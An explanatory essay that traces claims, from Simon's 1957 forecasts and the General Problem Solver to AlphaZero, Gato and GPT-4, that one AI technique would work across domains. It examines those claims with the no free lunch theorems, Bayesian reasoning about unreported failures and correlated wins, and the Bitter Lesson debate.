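# Claims that one AI technique would work across domains, and how they fared

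## What was claimed, and what "general" can mean

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have repeatedly found that a technique invented for one kind of problem also worked on others. Many of them inferred that because the technique had succeeded in several domains, it would succeed in the next. A domain here is a field of tasks with its own objects, data and measure of success, such as chess or the diagnosis of blood-clotting disorders. People have made this inference about programs that searched for mathematical proofs, about expert systems, about networks that learned to play video games and, most recently, about large language models.

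In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that taught itself board games. They wrote that their results demonstrated a general-purpose learning algorithm, "as evidenced by the same algorithm succeeding in multiple domains". The three domains were chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

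Some early AI researchers held a theory that would have justified calling a technique general after it worked in a single domain. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says that generation believed a few great principles underlay all intelligent behavior and could be isolated in chess as easily as anywhere else. Human experts fit this theory poorly. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) repeats an observation that Feigenbaum and two colleagues had published in 1971, that a chess master is unlikely to be an expert algebraist and that expertise transfers poorly from one specialty to another.

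### The techniques

The oldest technique in these claims is search. A search program generates possible solutions one at a time and tests each until one passes. Newell and Simon (1976), two founders of AI, argued in their Turing Award lecture that for a machine with limited resources, intelligence means choosing wisely what to do next. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides this choice without guaranteeing a solution.

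If-then rules store a specialist's knowledge in small pieces, and a program that relies on such knowledge is called an expert system. Feigenbaum gives a rule from PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease: if the patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways and at least a mild defect in gas diffusion, and two measures of lung volume pass set thresholds, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9 on the program's scale) of emphysema. A separate component, the inference engine, links the rules into a line of reasoning. In PUFF it worked backward from a possible conclusion to the data that would support it.

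A neural network consists of layers of simple units connected to one another. Its knowledge is stored in the weights, which are numbers on those connections, rather than in rules that a person could read. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output and shifts each weight slightly to reduce that error.

In reinforcement learning the program has no correct answers to copy. It acts, receives rewards such as points in a game, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's 2015 paper on Atari video games, define the target as the largest expected value of

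rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at time t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. AlphaZero's only reward came at the end of each game that it played against itself: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.

Pretraining means training a network on a very large body of data before developers choose a specific use for it. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 start this way, usually by learning to predict the next word in text. Developers can then train the network further for a particular job or give it instructions.

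### Five senses of "general"

Researchers who called these techniques general meant at least five different things.

1. *Same program*: one program takes a new problem description and runs unchanged. The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw began in 1957, aimed at this.
2. *Same method, rebuilt*: people reuse a reasoning method but supply new knowledge for each domain. To make PUFF, engineers took MYCIN, an expert system for infectious diseases, removed its rules about infections and put in 55 rules about lungs.
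3. *Same algorithm, retrained*: one learning procedure, with fixed settings, produces a separate system for each domain. AlphaZero is general in this sense.
4. *Same architecture*: people use one neural network design on many kinds of data, with separate training. Engineers at Google designed the transformer for translating text, and others have since trained transformers on images and protein sequences.
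5. *Same trained model*: a single trained system handles many domains, and nobody retrains it for each. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used one set of weights to play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm.

The senses of "general" differ in the work people must do for each new domain. For GPS, someone had to write the problem in the program's format. For an expert system, someone had to spend weeks getting rules from a specialist. AlphaZero needs the rules of the new game and a new training run. A transformer needs a new dataset and often a new training objective. Only a single trained model lets a user try a new task just by describing it.

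That is why evidence for one sense does not carry over to another. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random weights, for about 9 hours in chess, 12 hours in shogi and 13 days in Go. The chess instance cannot play Go. It does not even have the right inputs, because the researchers encoded the board and the moves of each game from that game's own rules. So the three successes are decent evidence of a reusable learning algorithm and no evidence at all of a single trained model that plays everything. (Even the "fixed settings" come with a small reservation: the amount of random exploration and the schedule for the learning rate were exceptions.)

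The inference also fails in the other direction, from a general trained model to a general learning procedure. Suppose one language model answers questions in medicine and in law. The model is general over at least those two fields, but its training text contained a great deal of both. Its success therefore doesn't show that the same procedure would master a field nobody has written about, the way AlphaZero mastered games given only their rules. Similarly, if a transformer works on text and on images, the design is general, but the recipe may not be, because its success may depend on data and settings that people chose separately for each.

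Generality is also easier to achieve if a program doesn't have to perform well. Feigenbaum and his colleagues had concluded by 1971 that "general problem-solvers are too weak" to serve as the basis of high-performance systems. Almost half a century later, Silver and colleagues made much the same point about computer games, writing that the best chess programs could not be adapted to other games without substantial human effort, while programs built to play any game remained comparatively weak. AlphaZero was important because it seemed to avoid this trade-off, at least for board games.

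### The claims in their authors' words

The first claim in the table below comes from a banquet speech that Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. Simon and Newell published it as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat reported on a program that looked for new concepts and heuristics in eight task domains, including number theory, microchip design and the design of fleets for a war game. The claim about Gato is a May 2022 tweet by Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, as quoted by Marcus, a critic of the idea, in *What game over for the latest paradigm*. The claim about GPT-4 is the title of a 2023 paper by Microsoft's researchers.

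| Year | Subject | Claim | Sense that the evidence bore on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1958 | Heuristic programs (Simon and Newell, in Conversable Economist) | Machines' range of problems will be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" | Same method, rebuilt, at most |
| 1977 | Expert systems (Feigenbaum) | "Our agents must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor" | Same method, rebuilt |
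| 1983 | Eurisko (Lenat) | A growing understanding of "what it takes to find new concepts in other fields" | Same method, rebuilt |
| 2015 | Atari agent (Mnih and colleagues) | The first agent "capable of learning to excel at a diverse array of challenging tasks" | Same algorithm, retrained |
| 2018 | AlphaZero (Silver and colleagues) | A step closer to "a general game-playing system that can learn to master any game" | Same algorithm, retrained |
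| 2022 | Gato (de Freitas, in Marcus) | "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" | Same trained model |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (Microsoft) | "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" | Same trained model |

Unlike the others, Feigenbaum thought that a system's power came mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only very secondarily from the generality of the inference method. He expected a craft to carry over from field to field. He called it knowledge engineering, and it involved sitting with an expert, extracting rules and fitting them to existing tools.

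Several of the others hedged their claims. Lenat explained Eurisko's successes by listing the features of domains that suit such a program, but admitted that the argument was circular because he had derived the list from those successes. He wrote that only future work could test it. Silver and colleagues claimed only a step towards mastering any game.

### Simon's "machines that think"

Simon told his audience that there were now in the world "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He was summing up a collection of separate programs, each with one job, that he had listed earlier in the address. One, by O. G. Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen, learned to tell a letter O from a letter A. Another, by Newell, Shaw and Simon, discovered proofs of theorems. Others designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, played a fair game of checkers, played rudimentary chess or composed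 music. Simon warned that the successful examples were "still very few". Later writers often attach the remark to GPS, and Simon may well have been thinking of it too, since he and Newell were working on it at about this time (LispCast's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* dates its creation to 1957 and 1958).

The forecast went far beyond those examples. Simon said that operations research could handle well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. He said that most practical problems, such as an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, were not like this, but that heuristic programs would now be able to handle them too. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) quotes the closing summary, which declared the way open "to make the computer coextensive with the human mind". None of the programs on Simon's list did anything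 like drafting a policy.

He gave no date for that, only a "visible future". The ten-year limit applied to four narrower predictions: a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about computer programs. Conversable Economist's version of the fourth prediction ends at "qualitative statements", so almost any psychological theory would satisfy it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

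The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months. Acquisition Talk quotes his mock rule for would-be prophets, "Never make negative predictions." He also called it irresponsible to apply words like "think" and "create" to machines without carefully defining them. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon and Newell replied that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans", so they intended the remark literally.

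The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years after its deadline, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But programs of that type owed their strength to evaluation rules and tuning specific to chess, so they could not be used in other domains, such as theorem proving. Simon still defended the predictions. In an email exchange about where they had appeared (Rapaport and Simon 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in an equivalent position.

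Another of Simon's sentences has been quoted more misleadingly. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. Muehlhauser reread the passage and found that Simon also argued people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face service. Simon was still making a bold claim about what machines could do technically, but he was not forecasting that they would take over all the work.

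### Papers and their publicity

The public version of a technical claim usually drops the human contribution or uses a stronger sense of "general". Eurisko is an example of the first. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand before the program could work on the war game, and he went through its results about every twelve hours of machine time to remove heuristics he judged invalid. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for its tournament victory and the program about 40%. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's headline, *Eurisko, the computer with a mind of its own*, mentions only the program.

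Expert systems were exaggerated in a different way. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, complained of "unrealistic expectations about the state of the art" and partly blamed the flamboyant terms "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems". But Muehlhauser thinks the excitement in this period was mostly about commercially useful programs for narrow purposes, and very little of it was about human-level machines. If he is right, people expected too many narrow successes, which is a milder mistake than expecting one system to do everything.

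DeepMind's Atari paper reported results on 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on Google's research blog by two of the paper's co-authors, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), invited readers to imagine asking the Google app to "plan me a great backpacking trip through Europe", and hoped for discoveries in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics. The post worded all this as a hope, but results on 49 video games, each with an on-screen score and a small set of joystick actions, are no evidence that the technique could plan a trip.

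*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), published on DeepMind's website, described AlphaZero as "a single system" that had taught itself all three games. A reader would naturally take that phrase to mean one trained player. The journal article, written by many of the same people and dated the next day, says plainly that there were separate instances.

The meaning of de Freitas's tweet changed in a similar way, this time because of how people read it. Many took "The Game is Over!" to mean that DeepMind had already reached human-level reasoning. Ulanoff noted in *Game of Tweets* that the rest of de Freitas's thread listed what was still missing: scale, computational efficiency and better memory.

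## What a run of wins can prove: theorems and probability

Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that past wins can't show a technique will work in the next domain without an assumption about the problems still to come. Given such an assumption, we can calculate how much evidence each win provides, and the result depends heavily on how the builders picked their domains.

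### The no free lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready studied programs that search for the best point in a finite set. Each point has a value, which the program can find only by evaluating that point. A problem, f, is one complete assignment of values to points. A search rule uses the points and values already found to pick the next point, and never picks the same point twice.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give a compact form of the theorem. For any two search rules a and b, any number of looks m, any way c of scoring the results and any score k,

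Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

Here Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that rule a finds in m looks at problem f, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side counts how many of all possible problems a rule scores exactly k on. The two counts always match, so all search rules have the same average score.

This is easy to check in a small case. Take three points in a row (left, middle and right), each worth 0 or 1, which gives 2³ = 8 possible problems. Two search rules each check two points, and the score is the number of 1s found. Both rules start on the left. If "stay close" finds a 1 there, it checks the middle next; if it finds a 0, it checks the right. "Move away" does the reverse.

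| Values (left, middle, right) | Score of "stay close" | Score of "move away" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Both rules score 0 on two problems, 1 on four and 2 on two, for an average of 1. Whatever the first look finds, the middle value is 1 in half of the remaining possible problems, and so is the right value. The first value gives no information about the others, so a rule gains nothing by using it.

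By the same argument, a rule that beats random search on some problems must lose to it by the same total amount on the rest. Wolpert and Macready therefore warned that researchers who test an algorithm on a few sample problems should be "very wary of trying to generalize those results to other problems".

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies the idea to track records. He imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who each propose a search algorithm for every new problem. Smith's has won most of the time. One forecaster expects Smith to keep winning, while another expects Jones to win most of the time from now on. If all possible worlds count equally, the two forecasters do equally well on average, even if Jones has been proposing random search all along.

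(The theorem does have limits. It ignores running time, and it leaves out methods such as branch and bound, which exploit the structure of partial solutions instead of just looking at values.)

### Real problems have structure

Nobody meets all possible problems equally often. Suppose that in the three-point world neighbors tend to be alike, so that 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 never occur. On the six remaining problems, "stay close" scores 7 in total and "move away" scores 5. "Stay close" does worse on the two missing problems (1 against 3), but they don't affect its score in this world.

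Igel and Toussaint state that if every problem in a set is equally likely, all search rules tie on the set if and only if shuffling the values of any problem among the points always produces a problem in the set. The six problems above fail this test, because 0, 0, 1 can be shuffled into 0, 1, 0, which is not in the set. Most sets fail it. By their formula, only 15 of the 255 possible non-empty sets of three-point problems pass, and only 31 of the 65,535 sets of four-point problems. Any real limit on how steeply values can change between neighbors also breaks the tie. But a broken tie only means that some rule is better than another, perhaps by very little, which Igel and Toussaint call a "Free Appetizer".

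A bolder reply is that data from very different fields share the same kind of structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Random data almost never have a short program. The chance that a random string of bits can be compressed by 21 bits or more is under one in a million, whereas real datasets compress easily. The theorems for machine learning average over all possible datasets, so they average almost entirely over noise that nobody would try to learn from.

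Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether neural networks favor simple data too. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on the images. Such networks are designed for photographs, where nearby pixels are related. The network classified the rows well even though nearby pixels in these images were unrelated. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained copies of GPT-2, with random weights, gave higher probability to repetitive sequences than to irregular ones.

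The network's design gives it some preference for simplicity before any training. This makes it much less mysterious that one architecture works on many kinds of data. It doesn't show that any particular method will win in the next domain. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers fail on some simple problems with recursive structure, because they do a limited amount of computation on each input.

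Wolpert replies to such arguments that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems will turn up, so it is consistent with his theorems. He also argues that it isn't enough to observe that real problems are not uniformly distributed, because the algorithms tie again when averaged over all possible distributions of problems. A researcher therefore has to know which structure the problems have and pick an algorithm that fits. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that a critic can fairly ask Wolpert why he postulates any distribution over learning situations at all, including the uniform one.

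Wolpert seems right about the logic. But people can be right that a technique is general without proving that it works in every possible world, as long as the actual domains are similar enough in the ways that matter to the technique. The theorem doesn't settle whether they are.

### Five wins in five domains

Suppose that a general method wins in a new domain with probability 0.9 and a narrow one with probability 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) A method is tried in five domains drawn at random and wins in all five. The probability of this is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if the method is general, and 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, if it is narrow. The ratio is 3⁵ = 243, so the evidence favors generality by 243 to 1.

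The five wins are strong evidence, since together they multiply the odds of generality by 243. A skeptic who began at 100 to 1 against it should now put the odds at about 2.4 to 1 in favor. A loss counts for more than a win here, because a win multiplies the odds by 3 and a loss divides them by 7. One loss added to the five wins would cut the combined factor from 243 to about 35.

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, calls this reasoning a fallacy. A general method would pass the test, but a method specific to the test could pass too, so passing does not prove that a method is general. This is correct as deductive logic, but how strongly the wins support generality depends on how often a narrow method would pass. If a narrow method wins with probability 0.3 in each domain, five wins are strong evidence of generality. If it wins with probability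 0.8, because the tests are easy or the builders tuned the method to each one, the same five wins favor generality by only 1.8 to 1.

Five domains is also a small sample. A method that wins in 55% of domains has about a 5% chance of winning five times in a row.

The random draw matters even more than these probabilities. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected performance over a probability distribution of tasks. It distinguishes this from the model's score on a fixed set of tasks, which may be high even if the model fails on everything outside the set. A tester could estimate generality from a random sample, but nobody has a list of all domains to draw from. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) notes that the number of test cases needed to cover a space of tasks also grows exponentially with the number of ways the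 tasks can vary. In practice the builders usually choose the domains, as they did for the General Problem Solver.

### Unreported failures

Now suppose that the builders tried 20 domains and reported five wins. A reader learns only that the method won in at least five domains. A general method would almost certainly do that (the probability rounds to 1.00), but a narrow method would do it with probability 0.76. The reported wins are now very weak evidence of generality, favoring it by about 1.3 to 1.

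| Domains tried | Chance of at least five wins, general method | Chance of at least five wins, narrow method | Odds in favor of generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.0024 | 243 to 1 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.029 | 34 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.3 to 1 |

So two extra attempts are enough to remove most of the evidence. The table assumes that the builders would have reported exactly five wins even if they had more. If they would have reported every win, the 15 domains they didn't mention were losses, and five wins in 20 favors the narrow method by roughly 20 billion to 1. A reader who sees only the five wins can't tell these cases apart, so the most useful thing builders can publish is the list of domains they tried, preferably written down before they started.

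Selection does so much damage here because the sample is so small. Machine learning researchers constantly pick the best of many models with little harm when they have enough test examples. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone chose among 100 million models using 20,000 test examples, the winner's error on fresh examples would, with 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. Those examples all come from one domain, though. A claim about new domains has to count each domain as a single data point, which leaves only five.

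### Wins with a common cause

Multiplying five 3s together is valid only if the five results are independent. Suppose the narrow method wins whenever a domain has one helpful feature, such as an exact simulator, and 30% of domains have it. If the five domains are so alike that all or none of them have the feature, the narrow method wins all five with probability 0.3. If a general method's results are linked in the same way, it wins all five with probability 0.9. The ratio is then 3 to 1, the same as for a single win.

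A reader will rarely be sure that the domains are linked, but even a suspicion weakens the evidence. If there is an even chance that they are linked, odds of 243 to 1 fall to about 5 to 1. If the chance is one in ten, they fall to about 19 to 1. The odds fall this far because a narrow method hardly ever wins five independent contests, so even an unlikely common cause soon becomes the best explanation of its success.

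AlphaZero won at chess, shogi and Go, which are all two-player board games with exact rules, no dice and a position that both players can see in full. Roitblat stresses that a computer can play games like these against another computer without any human help, which is what AlphaZero's training needed. If the three games were independent draws, the wins would favor generality by 27 to 1 on the numbers above. Because the games are so similar, the wins are quite good evidence about board games of this type but may amount to little more than one win as evidence about, say, running a hospital. One success in a domain that has no simulator would add more evidence than a fourth board game.

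### "The Bitter Lesson"

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) made a larger inference of the same kind, about a class of methods instead of a single technique. Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, argued that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods which exploit computing power are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

He gave four cases. In chess, programs based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. In Go, programs that combined search with learning from self-play had the same success about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, starting with a competition in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In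 computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

He concluded from these that building researchers' knowledge into a system helps in the short term, but progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up search and learning. He argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually overtake the others.

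This argument generalizes from a list of wins, and it has the weaknesses of any such list. Sutton picked the cases, describing them as some of the most prominent, and he listed no failures. In all four, it is easy to check whether an answer is right, because a game has a winner and a recording or photograph can come with the correct transcript or label. The lesson is also hard to refute, because in a field where built-in knowledge still leads, enough computation may simply not be available yet.

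The class of search and learning methods is also very broad. It includes both the search program that won at chess and the hidden Markov model, the statistical method in the speech case, and neither could do the other's task. So even if Sutton is right, a researcher entering a new field learns only that some form of search or learning will probably win there. His being right is not evidence that any one existing program or algorithm is general. The chess case also supports him less clearly than he suggests, because Deep Blue relied heavily on evaluation rules specific to chess.

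Brooks, a roboticist, replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. The most important of his six objections is that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks to recognize an object anywhere in an image, chose the architecture and training regime for each problem, and labeled huge datasets with what they wanted the system to learn. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out. His other objections were mostly about resources: training was too expensive for universities, Moore's law was slowing down, and the computers in a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20.

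Sutton had partly conceded Brooks's point by writing that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances. Their main disagreement is whether such design work is specific to a domain. Goldblum and colleagues later weakened Brooks's example by finding that convolutional networks also learn from tables with no spatial structure. But Brooks was right that the phrase "the same method" can leave out a lot of labor.

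More recent evidence bears on the role of computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models. At almost the same time Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, wrote on the social network X that people often overestimate the computation behind its models, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. (In a discussion under backslashN's post on the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest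 models to have used more.)

This is evidence against a crude version of Sutton's lesson, in which researchers need only wait for bigger computers, but much weaker evidence against his advice not to build in domain knowledge. A more efficient training method is an algorithmic improvement, but it is also the kind of general method he recommended.

We also can't cleanly divide the credit between algorithms and computation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his made-up example, the same change makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Finding improvements also takes computation, because researchers have to run experiments to see which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute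 explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor can be human or AI and compute is what researchers use for experiments. With those exponents, doubling compute while holding labor fixed speeds up progress by about 37%. Some of the progress that Kaplan credits to algorithms therefore comes indirectly from computing power, so his account is closer to Sutton's than it first appears.

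## A list of solved problems: the General Problem Solver

Before the General Problem Solver (GPS), Newell, Shaw and Simon had written the Logic Theorist, which could only prove theorems in propositional logic because all of its methods and knowledge were about logic. For GPS, they separated the part of the program that solves problems from the part that describes a particular task. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), a survey of Newell's career by two of his collaborators, quotes him as saying that this made GPS the first program "to have pretensions to generality".

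Generality in this "same program" sense is fairly easy to test, because the program either solves a new problem or doesn't. In the 1960s George Ernst and Newell tested the General Problem Solver this way on eleven tasks.

### Means-ends analysis

The main method in GPS came from watching people. Newell and Simon asked subjects to think aloud while they solved logic problems, and noticed that people often chose a step because it would remove some difference between what they had and what they wanted. This is means-ends analysis, and GPS did it in a loop:

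1. Compare the current state with the goal. If they match, stop.
2. Pick the most important difference.
3. Look up an operator (an action) that reduces that kind of difference.
4. Apply the operator. If the current state doesn't allow it, make a subgoal of reaching a state that does, and work on the subgoal in the same way.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new state.

Laird and Rosenbloom give the example of someone at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who wants to get to an office in Menlo Park, California. The most important difference between the current state and the goal is a distance of more than 2,000 miles, and the operator for reducing it is a flight. The traveler is not at an airport and has no ticket, so getting to an airport and getting a ticket become subgoals. GPS identified such subgoals by choosing an operator first and only then checking whether it could be applied.

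The missionaries and cannibals problem shows the same thing in a form that GPS actually worked on. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river from left to right in a boat that holds two people. If the cannibals on either bank ever outnumber the missionaries there, they eat them. GPS had three types of goal (transform one state into another, reduce a difference, apply an operator), and the method can begin like this:

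1. *Transform* the starting position into one with everybody on the right.
2. *Reduce* a difference: there are three cannibals too many on the left.
3. *Apply* a crossing with two cannibals. This is allowed, so three missionaries and one cannibal remain on the left.
4. *Transform* the new position into the final one.
5. *Reduce* a difference: there is still one cannibal too many on the left.
6. *Apply* a crossing with that cannibal. This fails, because the boat is on the right.
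7. *Reduce* the new difference: the boat is on the wrong side.
8. *Apply* a crossing back with one cannibal.

The boat is now on the left again, and the program can return to sending cannibals across. (It starts with cannibals only if the programmer has ranked that difference first.)

The shortest solution takes eleven crossings, and the sixth is awkward. One missionary and one cannibal are left on the starting bank, and the boat has to bring one more of each back. This doubles the number of people on the wrong side, so the differences between the current state and the final one give no reason to do it. A program makes the move only because somebody has to row the boat back and every other crew would break the rules or undo the previous crossing.

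### What people had to supply

*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes how one version of the program divided the work. The core dealt with objects, operators and differences in the abstract. For each class of problems, people wrote a separate "task environment" containing everything specific to it. Only two task environments were complete in this version, one for logic and one for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle.

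The core of GPS took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic environment about 2,100 and the missionaries environment about 900. So the part written specially for logic was almost half as big as the general part. It included routines that compared two logical expressions to find their differences, the operators, and the "table of connections", which listed the operators relevant to each difference. The guide goes through about eighteen routines, tables and lists that GPS might need for a new task.

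One of Newell's sample problems was to transform "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". A person can do this in three steps: swap the two sides of the "and", rewrite "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q", and swap the two sides of the "or". To find such steps, GPS needed a way to detect differences in order and in connectives, such as "implies" in place of "or", and a record of which rules change each. People had put both into the logic environment. GPS had to find which rules to use, in what order and on which parts of the expression.

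### The eleven tasks

Earlier versions of GPS had solved three kinds of problem. In *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, Ernst and Newell (1967) gave a revised version eleven tasks. They mostly changed how the program represented problems, since a core that can in principle work on anything is of little use if nobody can describe the problem to it.

| Task | The problem | Result |
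| --- | --- | --- |
| Missionaries and cannibals | Get all six people across the river | Solved |
| Father and sons | Cross a river in a boat that can hold the father or both sons | Solved |
| Monkey and bananas | Reach hanging bananas by moving a box and climbing on it | Solved |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Solved |
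| Three coins | Make three coins show the same face in exactly three moves, turning over two each time | Solved |
| Water jugs | Measure two gallons with a five-gallon and an eight-gallon jug | Solved, but the program "stumbled onto" the solution |
| Integration | Find the integral of a formula | Solved |
| Predicate calculus | Prove a theorem in a logic that includes "for all" and "there exists" | Solved |
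| Parsing | Find the grammatical structure of a sentence | Solved |
| Letter series | Continue a sequence of letters that follows a pattern | Solved |
| Bridges of Königsberg | Find a walk that crosses each of the city's seven bridges exactly once | Not solved, because no such walk exists |

The water jug result shows what happens when the differences are a poor guide. One solution is to fill the five-gallon jug, pour it into the eight-gallon jug, fill the five-gallon jug again and top up the larger one, which leaves two gallons in the smaller. The amount in the smaller jug goes from 0 to 5 to 0 to 5 to 2, so until the last step it is never closer to two gallons than at the start. A program that tries to reduce the difference between the current amount and two gallons therefore gets almost no help and has to find the answer mostly by trial and error.

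GPS failed in a different way on the Königsberg bridge problem. Leonhard Euler showed in the 18th century that the walk is impossible. Each time a walker passes through one of the city's four land areas, they use up two of its bridges, so only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four do. Euler's proof covers every possible walk, but GPS could only build walks one bridge at a time until each got stuck, and it had no operator for counting the bridges in each area.

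### The price in logic problems

The revised program was worse at logic, GPS's original task. Ernst and Newell had simplified the differences the program used, and it could no longer solve many of the logic problems that the earlier version had solved. The earlier version had routines written specially to compare logical expressions. Relying more on such routines can improve a program's performance on one task, but it leaves less of the program that can be reused for others.

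So as the list grew from three kinds of task to eleven, the program lost some of its ability in logic. A count of domains doesn't show this loss, because logic counts as one domain whether the program solves many logic problems or few.

Ernst and Newell also left out games, where an opponent chooses every second move, and tasks that nobody had formulated as a heuristic search through states. For each of the eleven tasks, a person had already decided what would count as a state, an operator and a difference.

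Deciding which features of a situation matter can be most of the work of solving a problem. Laird and Rosenbloom point out that it is a key part of solving any problem, and GPS never had to do it. In the traveler's problem, locations, tickets and money matter, but the color of the taxi doesn't. Simon later worked on this step with John Hayes in a project called UNDERSTAND.

Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, treated "power versus generality" as a dispute that had shaped the field. The first AI programs each did one difficult thing, such as playing checkers or proving theorems. From the mid-1960s, many researchers wanted programs with common sense and turned to small puzzles like the monkey and bananas, which would have seemed insignificant a few years earlier. By 1975, attention had moved back to large practical problems, now using programs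 full of specialist knowledge. Newell warned that he was "not just a participant but a partisan" in some of this history. His account suggests that researchers chose the puzzles to study how a program might reason about everyday situations, rather than to impress anyone by solving them.

### McDermott on names

The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought much of the trouble came from the name. His paper *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) attacked his colleagues' habit of naming programs after the abilities they hoped the programs would have. His best-known example, which the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces via the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, is a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott says this researcher is "merely begging the question" and should instead call the loop "G0034" and see whether he can still convince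 anyone that it implements part of understanding.

McDermott was ruder about GPS, in a passage that C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes. By 1976, he wrote, the abbreviation was "a colorless term denoting a particularly stupid program to solve puzzles", but the full name had caused "a lot of needless excitement and distraction". He jokingly suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead, which is also a decent description. The states of a problem form a network linked by operators, and GPS moved through it by looking at particular differences between its current state and the goal.

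With McDermott's name for the program, the claim becomes "A Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher solved ten problems that people had written down as networks." This is true and mildly interesting, but nobody would read it and expect the same program to run a company.

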